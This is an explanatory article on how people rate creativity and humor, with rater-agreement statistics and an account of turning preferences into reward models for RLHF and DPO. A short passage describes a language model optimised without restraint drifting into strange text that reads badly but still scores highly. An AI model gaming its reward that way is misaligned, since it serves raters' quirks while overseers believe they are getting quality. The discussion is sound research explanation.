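# What Human Raters Reward When They Judge a Response as Creative or Witty

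## How creativity and wit are rated, and how ratings become a reward

Psychologists, magazine editors and AI companies all ask people to judge how creative or funny a text is. Psychologists use the judgments to measure creative ability and to study what helps or hinders it. AI companies use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare a model's replies, and further training pushes the model toward the replies they preferred. A rater, the person who scores a response or picks the better of two, reacts to the whole text rather than to the idea alone. Surface features such as length, vocabulary, tone and layout can change while the idea or joke stays the same, and those changes may raise the rating.

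In *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, Kornish and Jones (2021) padded the descriptions of 29 product ideas that students had written for a course project, and raters gave the longer versions slightly higher creativity scores on average. One idea was a large box of durable plastic, modeled on a cardboard box, with slots for shelves that divide it into compartments, so that people could store fragile items with everything else. The rewrite lengthened its description from 239 to 403 characters without adding new information. It repeats that the plastic makes the box durable, mentions that the box is pretty large, and explains that separate compartments keep fragile items in place.

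A rater who prefers the longer wording may be rewarding the idea, if the extra sentences made it easier to picture, or the writer's apparent effort, or just the number of words. We can't tell which from the score alone. Kornish and Jones claim only that length raises perceived creativity, and they deny that a longer description makes the underlying idea more creative.

### Creativity, humor and charm

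Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both novel and useful, but Kim and Runco (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that researchers have never agreed on a formula for combining the two. The formula can change how ideas rank. If one idea scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for usefulness, on scales from 0 to 1, and another scores 0.5 on both, adding the scores makes the ideas equal. Multiplying them gives 0.09 and 0.25, which ranks the balanced idea higher. Kim and Runco object to both rules because addition lets an airplane made of cinderblocks score well on originality alone, and multiplication turns two middling scores into a poor one. They propose a weighted geometric mean, which with equal weights is the square root of the product and gives 0.3 and 0.5 here. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Kim and Runco note that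 cultures and fields of work value novelty and usefulness differently. A rater who gives a single score for creativity chooses the weights privately.

Humor has no settled theory. Warren, Barsky and McGraw, who reviewed more than a century of research, count over twenty theories of what makes things funny. They conclude that people are amused when something seems wrong or threatening and, at the same time, harmless. On this account, a tickle is amusing when it comes from a parent but not when it comes from a stranger. They found no evidence that humor requires surprise, and cite controlled studies in which stand-up routines drew more laughter when the punchlines were easier to predict. In *Play-mirth theory*, Hatzithomas (2024) relays the objection to this account that if every broken rule of language were funny, ordinary conversation would be constantly amusing. Hatzithomas instead proposes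 that humor comes from a rapid shift from a serious to a more playful reading, provided that the shift suits the listener's motives. In both theories, whether a joke is funny depends on the listener, so a grader could not use even a correct theory to determine how funny a joke is for everyone.

Wit is narrower than creativity. *Broadening Humor* (Ruch, Heintz and colleagues, 2018) treats it as one of eight comic styles, which also include fun, nonsense and irony. A witty person connects unrelated thoughts on the spot, typically with a surprising punch line, and looks for an audience that appreciates brief, pointed remarks. Padding can therefore ruin a witty remark, even if it would leave a product idea intact.

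Charm is the least precise of these terms. In ordinary use it means a manner that pleases through warmth, playfulness or a sense of personality. Two chat replies can convey the same information and differ only in charm.

None of these qualities can be checked against a correct answer, as a sum can. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) suggest in *Consensual Assessment* that it may be impossible to spell out ultimate objective criteria for creativity, because judgments of it depend on time and place, as judgments of physical attractiveness do. Their working definition for research is that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is.

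### How researchers collect the judgments

In 1982, the social psychologist Teresa Amabile set out the Consensual Assessment Technique, a procedure based on that working definition. Several judges score the same products, such as collages, haiku or cartoon captions. They must know the field but need not excel in it. Physics and computer programming require a small circle of expert raters, people with professional standing in the field, but lay raters, who lack that standing, have also given consistent scores for paper collages. The judges work alone, without training or detailed criteria. They see the products in different random orders and compare them with one another instead of with the masterpieces of the form. If the scores show enough inter-rater reliability (the degree to which different raters give the same responses similar scores), the researcher averages them.

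Hennessey and colleagues state that, in this method, reliability among the judges is by definition equivalent to validity, so when appropriate judges agree that a product is highly creative, researchers must accept that it is. But judges can also agree because they share a taste. If ten judges all prefer long answers, averaging their ratings cancels their individual quirks but keeps the shared preference for length. Hennessey and colleagues do address a related problem, that judges may call a product creative merely because they like it or find it well made. They recommend collecting separate ratings of technical quality and, where appropriate, aesthetic appeal, at least when researchers apply the technique to a new task. They also suggest measuring objective features of the products, where that is easy, and correlating them with the creativity scores.

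For short ideas, the usual instrument is the alternate uses task, in which people list unusual uses for a common object. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,813 answers about a shoe and a fork, some from students and some from ChatGPT. One student suggested painting with the fork, and another suggested laying it across an anthill as a bridge for the ants. Two raters scored the originality of every answer from 1 to 5. Unlike judges in Amabile's procedure, they first received intensive training to consider how uncommon, remote from ordinary thinking, and clever each idea was. *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) defines a clever solution as one that is insightful or witty, so a rater who gives an idea a higher score for its wit is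 following the instructions.

Counting how many people gave each answer can replace some of this judgment. In *The impact of physical exercise on convergent and divergent thinking*, an answer that only 5% of the group gave earned one point for originality, and an answer that only 1% gave earned two. Anyone can check such a score, but it measures only rarity, so a useless answer gets full marks if it is rare enough.

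Numerical scales let raters express degrees of merit, but one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Pairwise preferences avoid this problem because a rater only picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. AI developers collect these choices in large numbers. But a choice doesn't record why the rater preferred one response or by how much. A rater who finds two jokes equally funny may still have to choose, and may then pick the one with a friendlier opening or a tidier layout.

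### When a preference counts as a bias

Liking long or friendly text is a bias only when it affects a score that people read as a measure of something else. To show such a bias, a researcher has to keep the idea constant, vary the surface feature and check whether the ratings change. The researcher also has to establish that the feature is not part of what the raters had to judge.

A 1994 experiment described by Hennessey and colleagues meets both requirements, although it tested a label rather than wording. Undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some were told the artists' true ages, some were given reversed ages, and some were given no information. Raters with age information, true or false, gave the same collages higher creativity scores than raters without it, even though the artist's age is not part of the collage.

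Whether wording should affect a rating usually depends on what raters are asked to judge. A cheerful tone is irrelevant to the novelty of a storage box, but it is most of what raters are judging when they choose the more charming of two replies. A joke's timing depends on its wording, so a researcher who claims to have rephrased a joke without altering it needs evidence for that claim.

The hardest case is elaboration, the amount of detail in which someone expresses an idea, which researchers often measure by counting words. Some measures of creativity include elaboration, and by their standards a rater who rewards detail is judging correctly. In *Mediating role of cognition and social cognition on creativity*, which used the long-established Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, participants completed unfinished figures and earned one elaboration point for every detail they added. The exercise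 study scored verbal answers in the same way. "A door stop" scores 0 for elaboration, while a door stop that keeps a door from slamming shut in a strong wind scores 2, one point for the slamming and one for the wind. *Judging Popular Novels as Creative Products* (Form, Aue and Kaernbach, 2019) describes a questionnaire for lay judges with three dimensions: novelty, resolution (how well the product does its job) and style, which was originally called "Elaboration and Synthesis".

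The exercise study and the Torrance test record elaboration separately from originality, but this separation is lost if detail also raises the originality score. Domanti and colleagues quote a machine-written use for a shoe, a "Portable Zen Garden". The full answer is to fill the shoe with fine sand and add pebbles and a rake made from toothpicks, and it ends with a promise of relaxation for the foot-weary. The three-word version is exactly as uncommon as the long one. Someone rating usefulness might fairly give credit for the sand and the rake, because they show how a shoe could serve as a garden, but the promise of relaxation only makes the idea sound more appealing.

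The storage box example has a similar complication. Kornish and Jones wrote a third version, as long as the padded one, that adds removable pads and an ergonomic handle. It is debatable whether this is still the same idea, so they asked a few people to rate how much the versions of all 29 ideas differed in content, from 1 (essentially no difference) to 4 (a large difference). The average was 1.83 for padding and 2.31 for concrete details. Whether two versions express the same idea is evidently a matter of degree, and the case for a length bias is strongest where the extra words add the least information.

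### From preferences to a reward

To train a language model on pairwise preferences, developers first turn the choices into numbers. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a score *s* and ties the gap between two scores to the chance that one response beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

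If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. If raters prefer A in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the predictions. The formula also uses one scale for all raters, so a joke that wins 60% of comparisons because 60 raters in 100 love puns and 40 hate them gets the same lead as one that wins 60% because every rater finds it slightly better.

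People cannot compare every reply a model might write, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model modified to take a prompt and a response and return a single number. Training adjusts it so that responses raters chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that raters would prefer one response to the other. The reward model can then score responses that no human has seen. Its training data show which response raters preferred, but do not rate the idea and the wording separately. Any feature that helps predict raters' choices can raise the score, even if raters would not defend it as a reason.

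The next step is preference optimization, in which developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model favors. In the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the language model as it was before this stage. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, averaged over the responses that the trained model produces. The penalty is needed because reward models make mistakes, and a language model optimized without restraint can drift into strange text that reads badly but still gets high scores. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a response that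 has become twice as probable loses 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07 points of reward. A smaller β reduces the penalty, which makes the optimization stronger.

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization in 2023. It trains the language model on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model's probabilities. The method keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and the coefficient β, so a surface feature that wins comparisons can influence the model this way too.

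Whether surface features do so in practice depends on three questions. The first is which features go with high ratings. Researchers can measure texts that people have already scored, but Kornish and Jones caution that ratings may correlate with length because more creative ideas take more words to express. The second is which features cause high ratings, which requires experiments that change the wording but keep the idea the same. The third is which features carry over into a trained model's writing. A feature that sways raters may affect their ratings too weakly for the reward model to learn it, or may add too little reward to outweigh the penalty, so researchers have to compare what the model writes before and after training.

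## How far raters agree with one another

Two people who score the same poem or joke usually agree only loosely, but the average scores of two large panels can match closely. A reward model learns from many individual choices, but its scores end up reflecting something close to the raters' average taste.

### What the agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which all raters gave the same verdict. This figure means little without knowing how often raters would agree by guessing. Two raters who flip coins to choose between two jokes agree half the time. Three are unanimous a quarter of the time, and five only about 6% of the time, so unanimity becomes rarer as the panel grows, even if tastes stay the same.

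Krippendorff's alpha corrects for guessing:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement among raters of the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the votes were reassigned at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for categorical ratings.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. Its two main forms are consistency and absolute agreement. Suppose one rater gives three jokes 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The consistency form equals 1 because the second rater's scores are all higher by the same amount, but the absolute-agreement form counts that gap as disagreement and equals 0.33.

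Cronbach's alpha describes a whole panel. It treats each rater like a question on a test and estimates how closely the panel's average would correlate with the average of another panel of the same size and kind. It also ignores generosity, and it rises with the number of raters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of that rise. If single raters correlate at *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of

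R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If the average correlation between pairs of raters, *r*, is 0.30, the average score from ten raters has a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. The reliability would be 0.68 with five raters and 0.98 with a hundred. A panel of people who agree rather poorly can therefore produce a very stable average.

### Why a reliable average can still be biased

Averaging scores removes only the raters' individual quirks, so a shared liking can make up a larger part of the average than of any single score. Suppose each score is the sum of three independent parts: the quality of the response (variance 1), a shared liking for surface features (variance 0.5), and the rater's personal taste (variance 3.5). The total variance is 5. Two raters share the first two parts, so their scores correlate at 1.5 / 5, or 0.30, as in the last example.

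Averaging the scores of ten raters divides the variance from personal taste by ten, to 0.35, and leaves the shared variance at 1.5. The average therefore has a variance of 1.85 and a reliability of 1.5 / 1.85, or 0.81. However, quality explains only 54% of that variance (1 / 1.85), and the liking for surface features explains 27%, up from 10% in a single rater's score. A hundred raters would raise the reliability to 0.98 and quality's share to 65%, but no number of raters could raise that share above two-thirds.

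These variances are invented. In real ratings, quality and shared liking both make raters agree, so nobody can use the scores alone to separate their effects.

A reward model fitted to many raters behaves in much the same way, even if only one person judged each pair. If half the raters love puns and half dislike them just as much, a pun gets no Bradley-Terry lead over an equally good joke. But if every rater has a 55% chance of picking the longer of two equally good replies, the longer reply gets a lead of about 0.20. More comparisons only make the estimate of that lead more precise.

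### Expert and lay panels

*Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) reports that panels following Amabile's technique usually reach reliabilities between 0.80 and 0.90. For a panel of ten, that range corresponds to correlations of about 0.29 to 0.47 between two judges, so the 0.30 used above is realistic, though near the low end.

A large panel of raters can appear to agree more than a small one even when its members agree less. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), 205 college students each spent ten minutes writing a haiku with a science-fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. Cronbach's alpha was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, but when the researchers estimated the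 students' alpha for a panel of ten, it fell to 0.58.

The Spearman-Brown formula can be run backward to get the correlation between two individual raters implied by each reported reliability. The table below gives that correlation for both groups and for two other panels. One was 14 people without art training who rated collages for Amabile. The other was five research assistants whom Dumas, Acar and colleagues trained to score children's ideas in *What Makes Children's Responses to Creativity Assessments Difficult to Judge Reliably?* (2023).

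| Panel | Raters | Reported reliability | Implied correlation between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poets rating poems | 10 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Students rating the same poems | 106 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| People without art training rating collages | 14 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Trained assistants rating children's ideas | 5 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The poetry study also has a real example of a reliable average that may measure the wrong thing. The students' average correlated with the poets' average at only 0.22. Random error can't explain so low a correlation, because two panels with these reliabilities could correlate at up to 0.88 if they were responding to the same quality. The students shared a standard that was mostly different from the poets', though it showed only weakly in any one student's ratings and became clear in the average of all 106.

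Kaufman and colleagues favor the poets' ratings because the technique treats experts as the judges of creativity in their field. The statistics alone don't show which panel's ratings were closer to real merit. Their later paper compares lay ratings to the People's Choice Awards, which may be a poor measure of creativity but a good one of commercial appeal.

Experts and novices agreed more about short stories than about poetry. In the later study, the average ratings of ten writers and a group of college students correlated at 0.71. The researchers had expected people to know fiction better than poetry. Still, the correlation fell short of the roughly 0.90 they wanted before letting novices replace experts in scoring individual work. The novices were also, again, much less consistent with one another than the experts were.

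*Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviews such comparisons and suggests using quasi-experts as a compromise, since they know more about a field than novices but lack an expert's standing. Expertise does not always bring agreement, though. Dumas and colleagues describe a study by Lu and Luh in which professional design engineers agreed with one another less about students' designs than nonexperts did. One explanation is that the engineers had seen different designs during their careers and so compared the students' work with different examples. Another is that they put less effort into judging student work.

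### Which answers split the judges

Dumas and colleagues asked 387 children aged 8 to 12 for ideas, such as a surprising way to use a backpack. Five assistants scored the originality of 10,449 answers from 1 to 5. As a panel they were consistent, with an alpha of 0.84, but all five gave the same score to only 588 answers, and the intraclass correlation for exact agreement was 0.22.

Whether consistency or exact agreement matters depends on how the ratings will be used. Consistency is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether originality correlates with some other trait. A school that uses a cutoff score to admit children to a program needs exact agreement, because a strict rater might exclude a child whom a lenient one would admit.

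Dumas and colleagues then tried to predict how much the five scores for each answer would differ. They used software to estimate originality from the distance in meaning between prompt and answer, so that they would not be using the judges' scores to predict disagreement in those same scores. The judges disagreed more about less original answers, longer answers, and answers from younger children and from boys. They also disagreed more about unusual uses for objects than about answers to the other two tasks, which asked for examples of something or for the end of a sentence. The predictors and their interactions together accounted for 72% of the variation in disagreement.

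For a toothbrush, one child wrote, "When it is alive it can brush your own teeth," and judges' scores ranged from 1 to 5. Judges who looked at the use saw a toothbrush brushing teeth, while those who looked at the premise saw a toothbrush that had come alive. Another child proposed attaching the inside of a lightbulb to a lunch pail to warm and light the food, and using the glass to protect the hand that reaches in. Scores for that answer ranged from 3 to 5. The researchers suspect that the answer was so wordy that the judges disagreed about its core idea.

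In this study, then, extra length made the judges' scores differ more. It may also have raised them, but an analysis of disagreement could not detect a preference for long answers shared by all five judges, because that preference would raise their scores together.

### Severity, workload and scored examples

Some raters score lower than others. In the poetry study, the poets' average was 3.09 and the students' was 4.47. The size of that gap is a little doubtful because the paper lists the students' highest average for a poem as 6.88 on a scale that ends at 6. The direction matches a study by Long and Pang, summarized by Dumas and colleagues, in which researchers scored sixth graders' ideas lowest, undergraduates scored them higher and teachers scored them highest. Agreement within each group was about the same across all three.

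A rater's severity doesn't affect the ranking when every rater scores every response, because a strict rater lowers all the averages equally. But if raters see different responses, a joke can score a point higher just because its rater was lenient. Pairwise preferences avoid this problem because they don't use a scale.

Workload affects agreement too. In another study that Dumas and colleagues review, Hass and colleagues trained crowdworkers to rate single ideas reliably, but the same approach failed when the workers had to give one score to a person's whole list of ideas. Forthmann and colleagues found that raters disagreed more when the sets of ideas were larger and more varied.

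Researchers mostly take precautions against fatigue in long sessions without measuring it. The five assistants read all the answers to a prompt before scoring any, partly so that their standards would drift less. Among 166 undergraduate judges studied by Ceh and colleagues, those who spent more time on the ratings were better at telling more creative ideas from less creative ones. Fatigue may therefore worsen ratings by making judges hurry, but the slower judges may also have been more conscientious to begin with.

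Laverghetta and colleagues tested whether showing raters scored examples first would reduce disagreement. Their 72 raters had degrees in science or engineering and rated the originality of solutions to practical problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. Thirty-seven of them first saw three solutions to the same problem, with scores of 1, 3 and 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.47 with scores from an earlier expert panel, compared with 0.44 for the 35 raters who saw no examples, and the difference was not statistically significant.

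The examples did change what the raters meant by originality. Raters who saw them tied originality less closely to remoteness, meaning how far an idea lies from everyday ones. The links with rarity and cleverness also shifted, but not significantly. Laverghetta and colleagues suggest that raters without examples had to search their memories for something to compare a solution with. These raters' written explanations did contain more comparisons.

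In Dollinger and Shafran's *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research* (2005), five psychologists viewed 16 drawings that covered the range of work in a previous study, and then rated new drawings alongside five artists. Kaufman and colleagues report that the two groups' ratings agreed closely (0.87 for quality of drawing and 0.90 for overall creativity). They point out that the study had no untrained novices for comparison, so the psychologists might have matched the artists without this preparation.

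Training can also give a panel one person's standard. In earlier work by Dumas and two colleagues, a professional actor scored a set of ideas first and helped design the training for the graduate students who scored the rest. The students then agreed closely with the actor, which is good evidence that they had learned the actor's standard. Their agreement would have been just as high if the actor had favored theatrical wording.

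### Agreement about jokes

Raters agree more about which of two jokes is funnier when the jokes are further apart in quality. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited five well-known figures from The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest, including the contest's creator, Bob Mankoff. For each of 50 cartoons, the experts chose the funnier caption in each of two pairs, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. In the easy pairs, contest voters had ranked one caption first and the other about 1,000th, and two experts picked at random agreed 77.3% of the time. In the hard pairs, with captions ranked about 30th and 300th, they agreed 67.7% of the time.

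The researchers call this agreement strong in the paper's main text, but in the appendix they call it fair to moderate, based on Fleiss' kappas of 0.36 and 0.23. The percentages suggest somewhat stronger agreement than the kappas do. If raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, 77.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.55. The reported 0.36 implies that the calculation used a chance rate of about 64%. The rate would be roughly that high if the researchers recorded each vote as for or against the voters' favorite, which the experts chose 78% of the time.

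Raters agreed much less about jokes written by language models. For *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), a project that trained a small model to write jokes, three people compared 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines. They were unanimous on 19 of the 60 pairs (31.7%). Three people choosing by coin flip would be unanimous on 15 pairs on average, and on 19 or more about one time in seven. On average, any two of the raters agreed on about 54% of the joke pairs. Agreement was this low even though the researchers had picked the three from 12 candidates partly because they agreed well in a qualifying test.

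The same paper reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.412, which it describes as moderate agreement. That figure covers the three people and Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that judged the same pairs. Including the model does not explain the high value, since it matched only 52.4% of the individual human votes. With agreement so close to half, alpha would be below 0.1 if it treated each vote as a choice between two jokes.

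The likely explanation is how the researchers labeled the votes, which they describe in a companion paper. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ranks nine language models by their jokes. Three people judged 90 pairs, a number kept small partly to limit fatigue. Alpha for the three people alone was 0.416. The paper separately lists panels that included models, including the three people plus Llama (0.432) and Llama with a second model and no people (0.505).

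For all these figures, the researchers labeled each vote with the name of the model whose joke won. If nine models won equally often, two votes drawn at random from the whole set would name different models eight times in nine, so the expected disagreement is 0.89. But each rater chose between only two jokes, and two raters guessing at random on the same pair would disagree half the time. Their alpha would be 1 − 0.50 / 0.89, or about 0.44. Ties and unequal numbers of wins would shift that value somewhat, but the human raters' 0.416 is about what guessing would produce. If the labels had been "left joke" and "right joke" instead, an alpha of 0.416 would have meant agreement on about 71% of the pairs.

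Ajayi and Mitra also report that two of the raters agreed with Llama about as well as they agreed with each other, and they take this as support for using the model as a judge. If human agreement was near chance, matching it provides little support.

A shared liking for surface features can also have the most influence in close contests like these. Suppose the variance of quality in the earlier example were 0.25 instead of 1, so that all the jokes were about equally good, and the rest stayed the same. The average of ten raters would still have a reliability of 0.68, but quality would explain 23% of the average's variance and the shared liking for surface features would explain 45%.

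## Features that go with high creativity ratings

Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether raters are responding to quality or to wording they all happen to like, so they also measure the texts. They count words, classify the vocabulary or estimate how loosely related the ideas are, then check which measurements rise with the scores. In a set of short stories from 11 languages, for example, longer stories scored higher in every language.

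Studies usually report how strongly a feature goes with creativity ratings as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in ratings that goes with the feature, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% of the variation and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%.

### Distance, rarity and detail in short ideas

*Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) analyzed unusual uses for everyday objects that 175 adults had thought of while lying in a brain scanner. Four raters scored the uses for creativity from 1 to 5, after learning to consider how uncommon, remote and clever each one was. Software can approximate remoteness by computing semantic distance, which is how far apart the object and the proposed use are in meaning.

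To do this, the software represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers derived from the texts in which the word occurs. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The distance between two words is

distance = 1 − cos(angle between their vectors)

Pen and paper often occur together, so the distance between them is small. The distance between pen and boat is large.

Beaty and colleagues started with 46 objects and selected 13, including a brick, a sock and a candle, for which semantic distance gave consistent results. For those objects, semantic distance correlated moderately with the human ratings. Participants had only five seconds to speak each answer, so elaboration had little chance to affect the result.

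Distance can be only weakly linked to originality ratings for single answers. Luchini, Moosa and colleagues, in *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives*, cite work by Organisciak and colleagues in which the correlation was only 0.20. They also cite Patterson and colleagues, who collected 102,672 answers in 12 languages and compared people's overall scores instead of single answers. The correlation was at least 0.30 in seven of the languages. Combining a person's answers cancels some of the noise in each one, as averaging over raters does.

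A large distance can also mean that an answer is irrelevant. Heinen and Johnson, whose study Beaty and colleagues describe, asked people for verbs to go with nouns. Distances were smallest when people had to give common verbs, larger for creative verbs, and largest for random ones. A rater who looks for originality may therefore reward distance only up to a point.

Rarity, the usual measure of uncommonness, has a different weakness because it depends on the size of the group. Forthmann, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *Are longer verbal expressions really semantically more similar to each other?*, give the example of four people listing uses for a knife. Three list only ideas that someone else also lists, and the fourth gets a point for being the only one to suggest a cake server. In a group of four hundred, someone else would probably have suggested it too. People who list more ideas also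 have more chances to hit on a unique one.

Even a strong correlation between ratings and either rarity or distance would be weak evidence of bias. The raters had instructions to reward uncommon and remote ideas, so the correlation would partly reflect those instructions.

Elaboration is harder to interpret because it affects both the ratings and the measurements. Raters tend to score wordier uses higher, which fits the small effect of padding in Kornish and Jones's experiment. But longer answers get lower scores on the simplest distance measures. Forthmann and colleagues encountered this problem in a study of 199 people who listed uses for a rope, a garbage bag and a paperclip. They measured elaboration by counting characters and computed distance by adding up the vectors of all the words in an answer.

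Forthmann and colleagues trace the distortion to a property of the vectors. If the numbers in any position don't average zero across the vocabulary, all words have something in common, whatever they mean. Adding words together builds up this common part, while their individual meanings partly cancel. Suppose the common part makes up a tenth of each vector's squared length, and the words of an answer are otherwise unrelated to the object and to one another. For an answer of *n* words, the cosine is then about

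cos = 0.1n / √(0.1n² + 0.9n)

The distance is 0.90 for one word, 0.81 for five and 0.77 for ten, although every word is equally unrelated to the object. The proportion of a tenth is invented. Beaty and colleagues note that removing words such as "the" and "have" before the calculation reduces the bias. Researchers can also rescale the vectors to remove the common part.

Some researchers multiply the vectors instead of adding them. This tends to reverse the bias, so longer answers get larger distances, and it brings the computed scores much closer to the human ones. Part of that improvement may come from elaboration, because raters also favor longer answers.

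### Vivid language and word count in stories

Stories give raters much more wording to react to. In *Beyond subjective judgments* (Zedelius, Mills and Schooler, 2018), students had 20 minutes to write a story about a character who suddenly gains some kind of power. The first study used 133 psychology students. The second used 128 students from various fields, about 30% of whom called themselves aspiring writers. Five or six trained raters scored every story on image (how vividly it evokes sights, sensations and feelings), voice (how distinctive its style is) and originality (how much its plot differs from those of other stories).

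Two programs then analyzed the texts. One measured cohesion and readability, and the other counted words in categories such as feelings or parts of the body. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each set of measurements explained in the two studies.

| Rated quality | Cohesion and readability | Selected word categories and style measures |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 25.1% and 36.5% | 37.6% and 39.4% |
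| Voice | 40.8% and 24.3% | 45.4% and 31.5% |
| Originality | 11.8% and 17.5% | none selected |

The most consistent predictor was referential cohesion, the degree to which sentences repeat one another's nouns and other content words. Stories with less repetition scored higher. When cohesion rose by one standard deviation and the other measurements stayed the same, the predicted Image score fell by about 0.42 standard deviations in both studies. The predicted Voice score fell by 0.58 in the first study and 0.44 in the second.

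Stories with more concrete words scored higher on Image, while those with more words such as "think" and "know" scored lower. Words for feeling and touch also predicted higher Image scores in both studies, but words for seeing and hearing did not. Stories scored higher on Voice when they used more personal-sounding language and more words missing from the program's dictionary.

Most of these links are unsurprising, because the raters had to judge style. Zedelius and colleagues illustrate the Image criterion with a nine-word sentence about starting to fly and a vivid 57-word alternative. A rater who follows that example will correctly reward elaboration.

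Originality concerns the plot, so it is a better test of whether wording influences how raters judge an idea. The measurements predicted it least well. The paper's text reports only one significant predictor, simple sentence structure in the second study. Its table lists two more: low cohesion in the first study and a less conversational, story-like style in the second. None of the three was significant in both studies. For the word categories, Zedelius and colleagues ran exploratory models with 90 predictors and found nothing significant. With so many predictors and only about 130 stories, those models could easily have missed a real effect.

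Originality correlated with Voice, at 0.41 and 0.44. The same raters scored both, so a distinctive style may have made plots seem fresher. People who write distinctively may also think up better plots.

Divergent semantic integration applies semantic distance to whole stories by averaging the distance between all pairs of words in a text. Each word's vector depends on its context, so "server" gets a different vector when it means a waiter than when it means a computer. A story that brings together distant subjects gets a high score. Luchini and colleagues cite earlier work in which the measure explained up to 72% of the variation in creativity ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

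Luchini and colleagues found weaker links between divergent semantic integration and creativity ratings in 997 English stories by 153 people. Each story had to include three given words and be five sentences long. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.53 on three subsets of 83 to 172 stories. Word count correlated more strongly with the ratings on every subset, at between 0.48 and 0.63.

Fluent raters scored 1,638 stories in 11 languages, all written in response to the words "pen", "paper" and "write". Longer stories tended to score higher, with correlations between word count (character count for Chinese) and score ranging from 0.26 to 0.63 across languages. Divergent semantic integration, which measures how much the words in a story differ in meaning, was computed on English translations and correlated with the scores at 0.21 to 0.76. Language models trained on such ratings predicted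 the scores better than either measure, so the raters were responding to more than length.

Kornish and Jones caution that ratings may rise with length only because better ideas need more words. If the quality of an idea correlates at 0.7 with the length of the story and at 0.8 with its rating, and length has no influence of its own, then length and rating will correlate at 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Luchini and colleagues found a correlation of about that size in one of their English subsets, but a strong bias toward length could also produce it.

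Adjusting the ratings for length would not show whether raters favor length itself, either. If good ideas take longer to tell, the adjustment removes some of the credit they deserve along with any bias. Effort and skill may also raise both length and quality. Typing speed may matter too, as Forthmann and others considered in their study of 199 people, because a fast typist can fit more detail into two and a half minutes.

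### Two kinds of reader

All these studies average the raters' scores, which hides differences in taste. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) instead models each reader's preferences separately. It combines five public collections with a total of 1,471 stories and film synopses, some by people and some by language models. The 101 readers who judged them were business students, crowdworkers, creative writing students, critics and professional writers.

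The researchers took 17 measurements of every text. Some covered sentences and vocabulary, including average sentence length, the depth of nested clauses, lexical diversity (how varied the words are) and a readability index based on long words. Others covered the range of topics, the number of different rhetorical devices and changes in mood between passages. One measured how predictable the text was to a small language model.

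The researchers added up each reader's scores for a text across all the qualities the reader had rated, then paired texts that the reader had given different totals. For each pair, they subtracted one text's 17 measurements from the other's. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, to predict from these differences which text the reader preferred. The forest also measured how much each feature helped with the prediction, which gave a list of 17 importance values for each reader. A clustering program sorted these lists into two groups without using information about who was an expert.

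Most of the business students and crowdworkers fell into one of two groups, whose choices were best predicted by sentence length, nested clauses, lexical diversity and readability. Most of the critics and professional writers fell into the other group, where the range of topics, variation in sentence length, rhetorical variety and emotional arc mattered more. The creative writing students were spread across both groups.

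Importance values can show that sentence length helps predict a reader's choices, but not whether the reader prefers long or short sentences. To find that out, Marco and colleagues compared the average measurements of the texts each group tended to favor. The business students favored machine-written synopses, which averaged 28 words per sentence, against 25 for the human ones, and scored as easier to read on the readability index. The critics favored human stories with darker or more changeable moods. On a scale of positive feeling from −1 to 1, synopses by the Argentine novelist Patricio Pron averaged 0.05 and GPT-4's averaged 0.78.

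The result for lexical diversity is less trustworthy. The paper defines the measure as the number of words divided by a count of text segments, which can't be negative, yet it lists averages of −646 for the human writers' synopses and −239 for the machine's.

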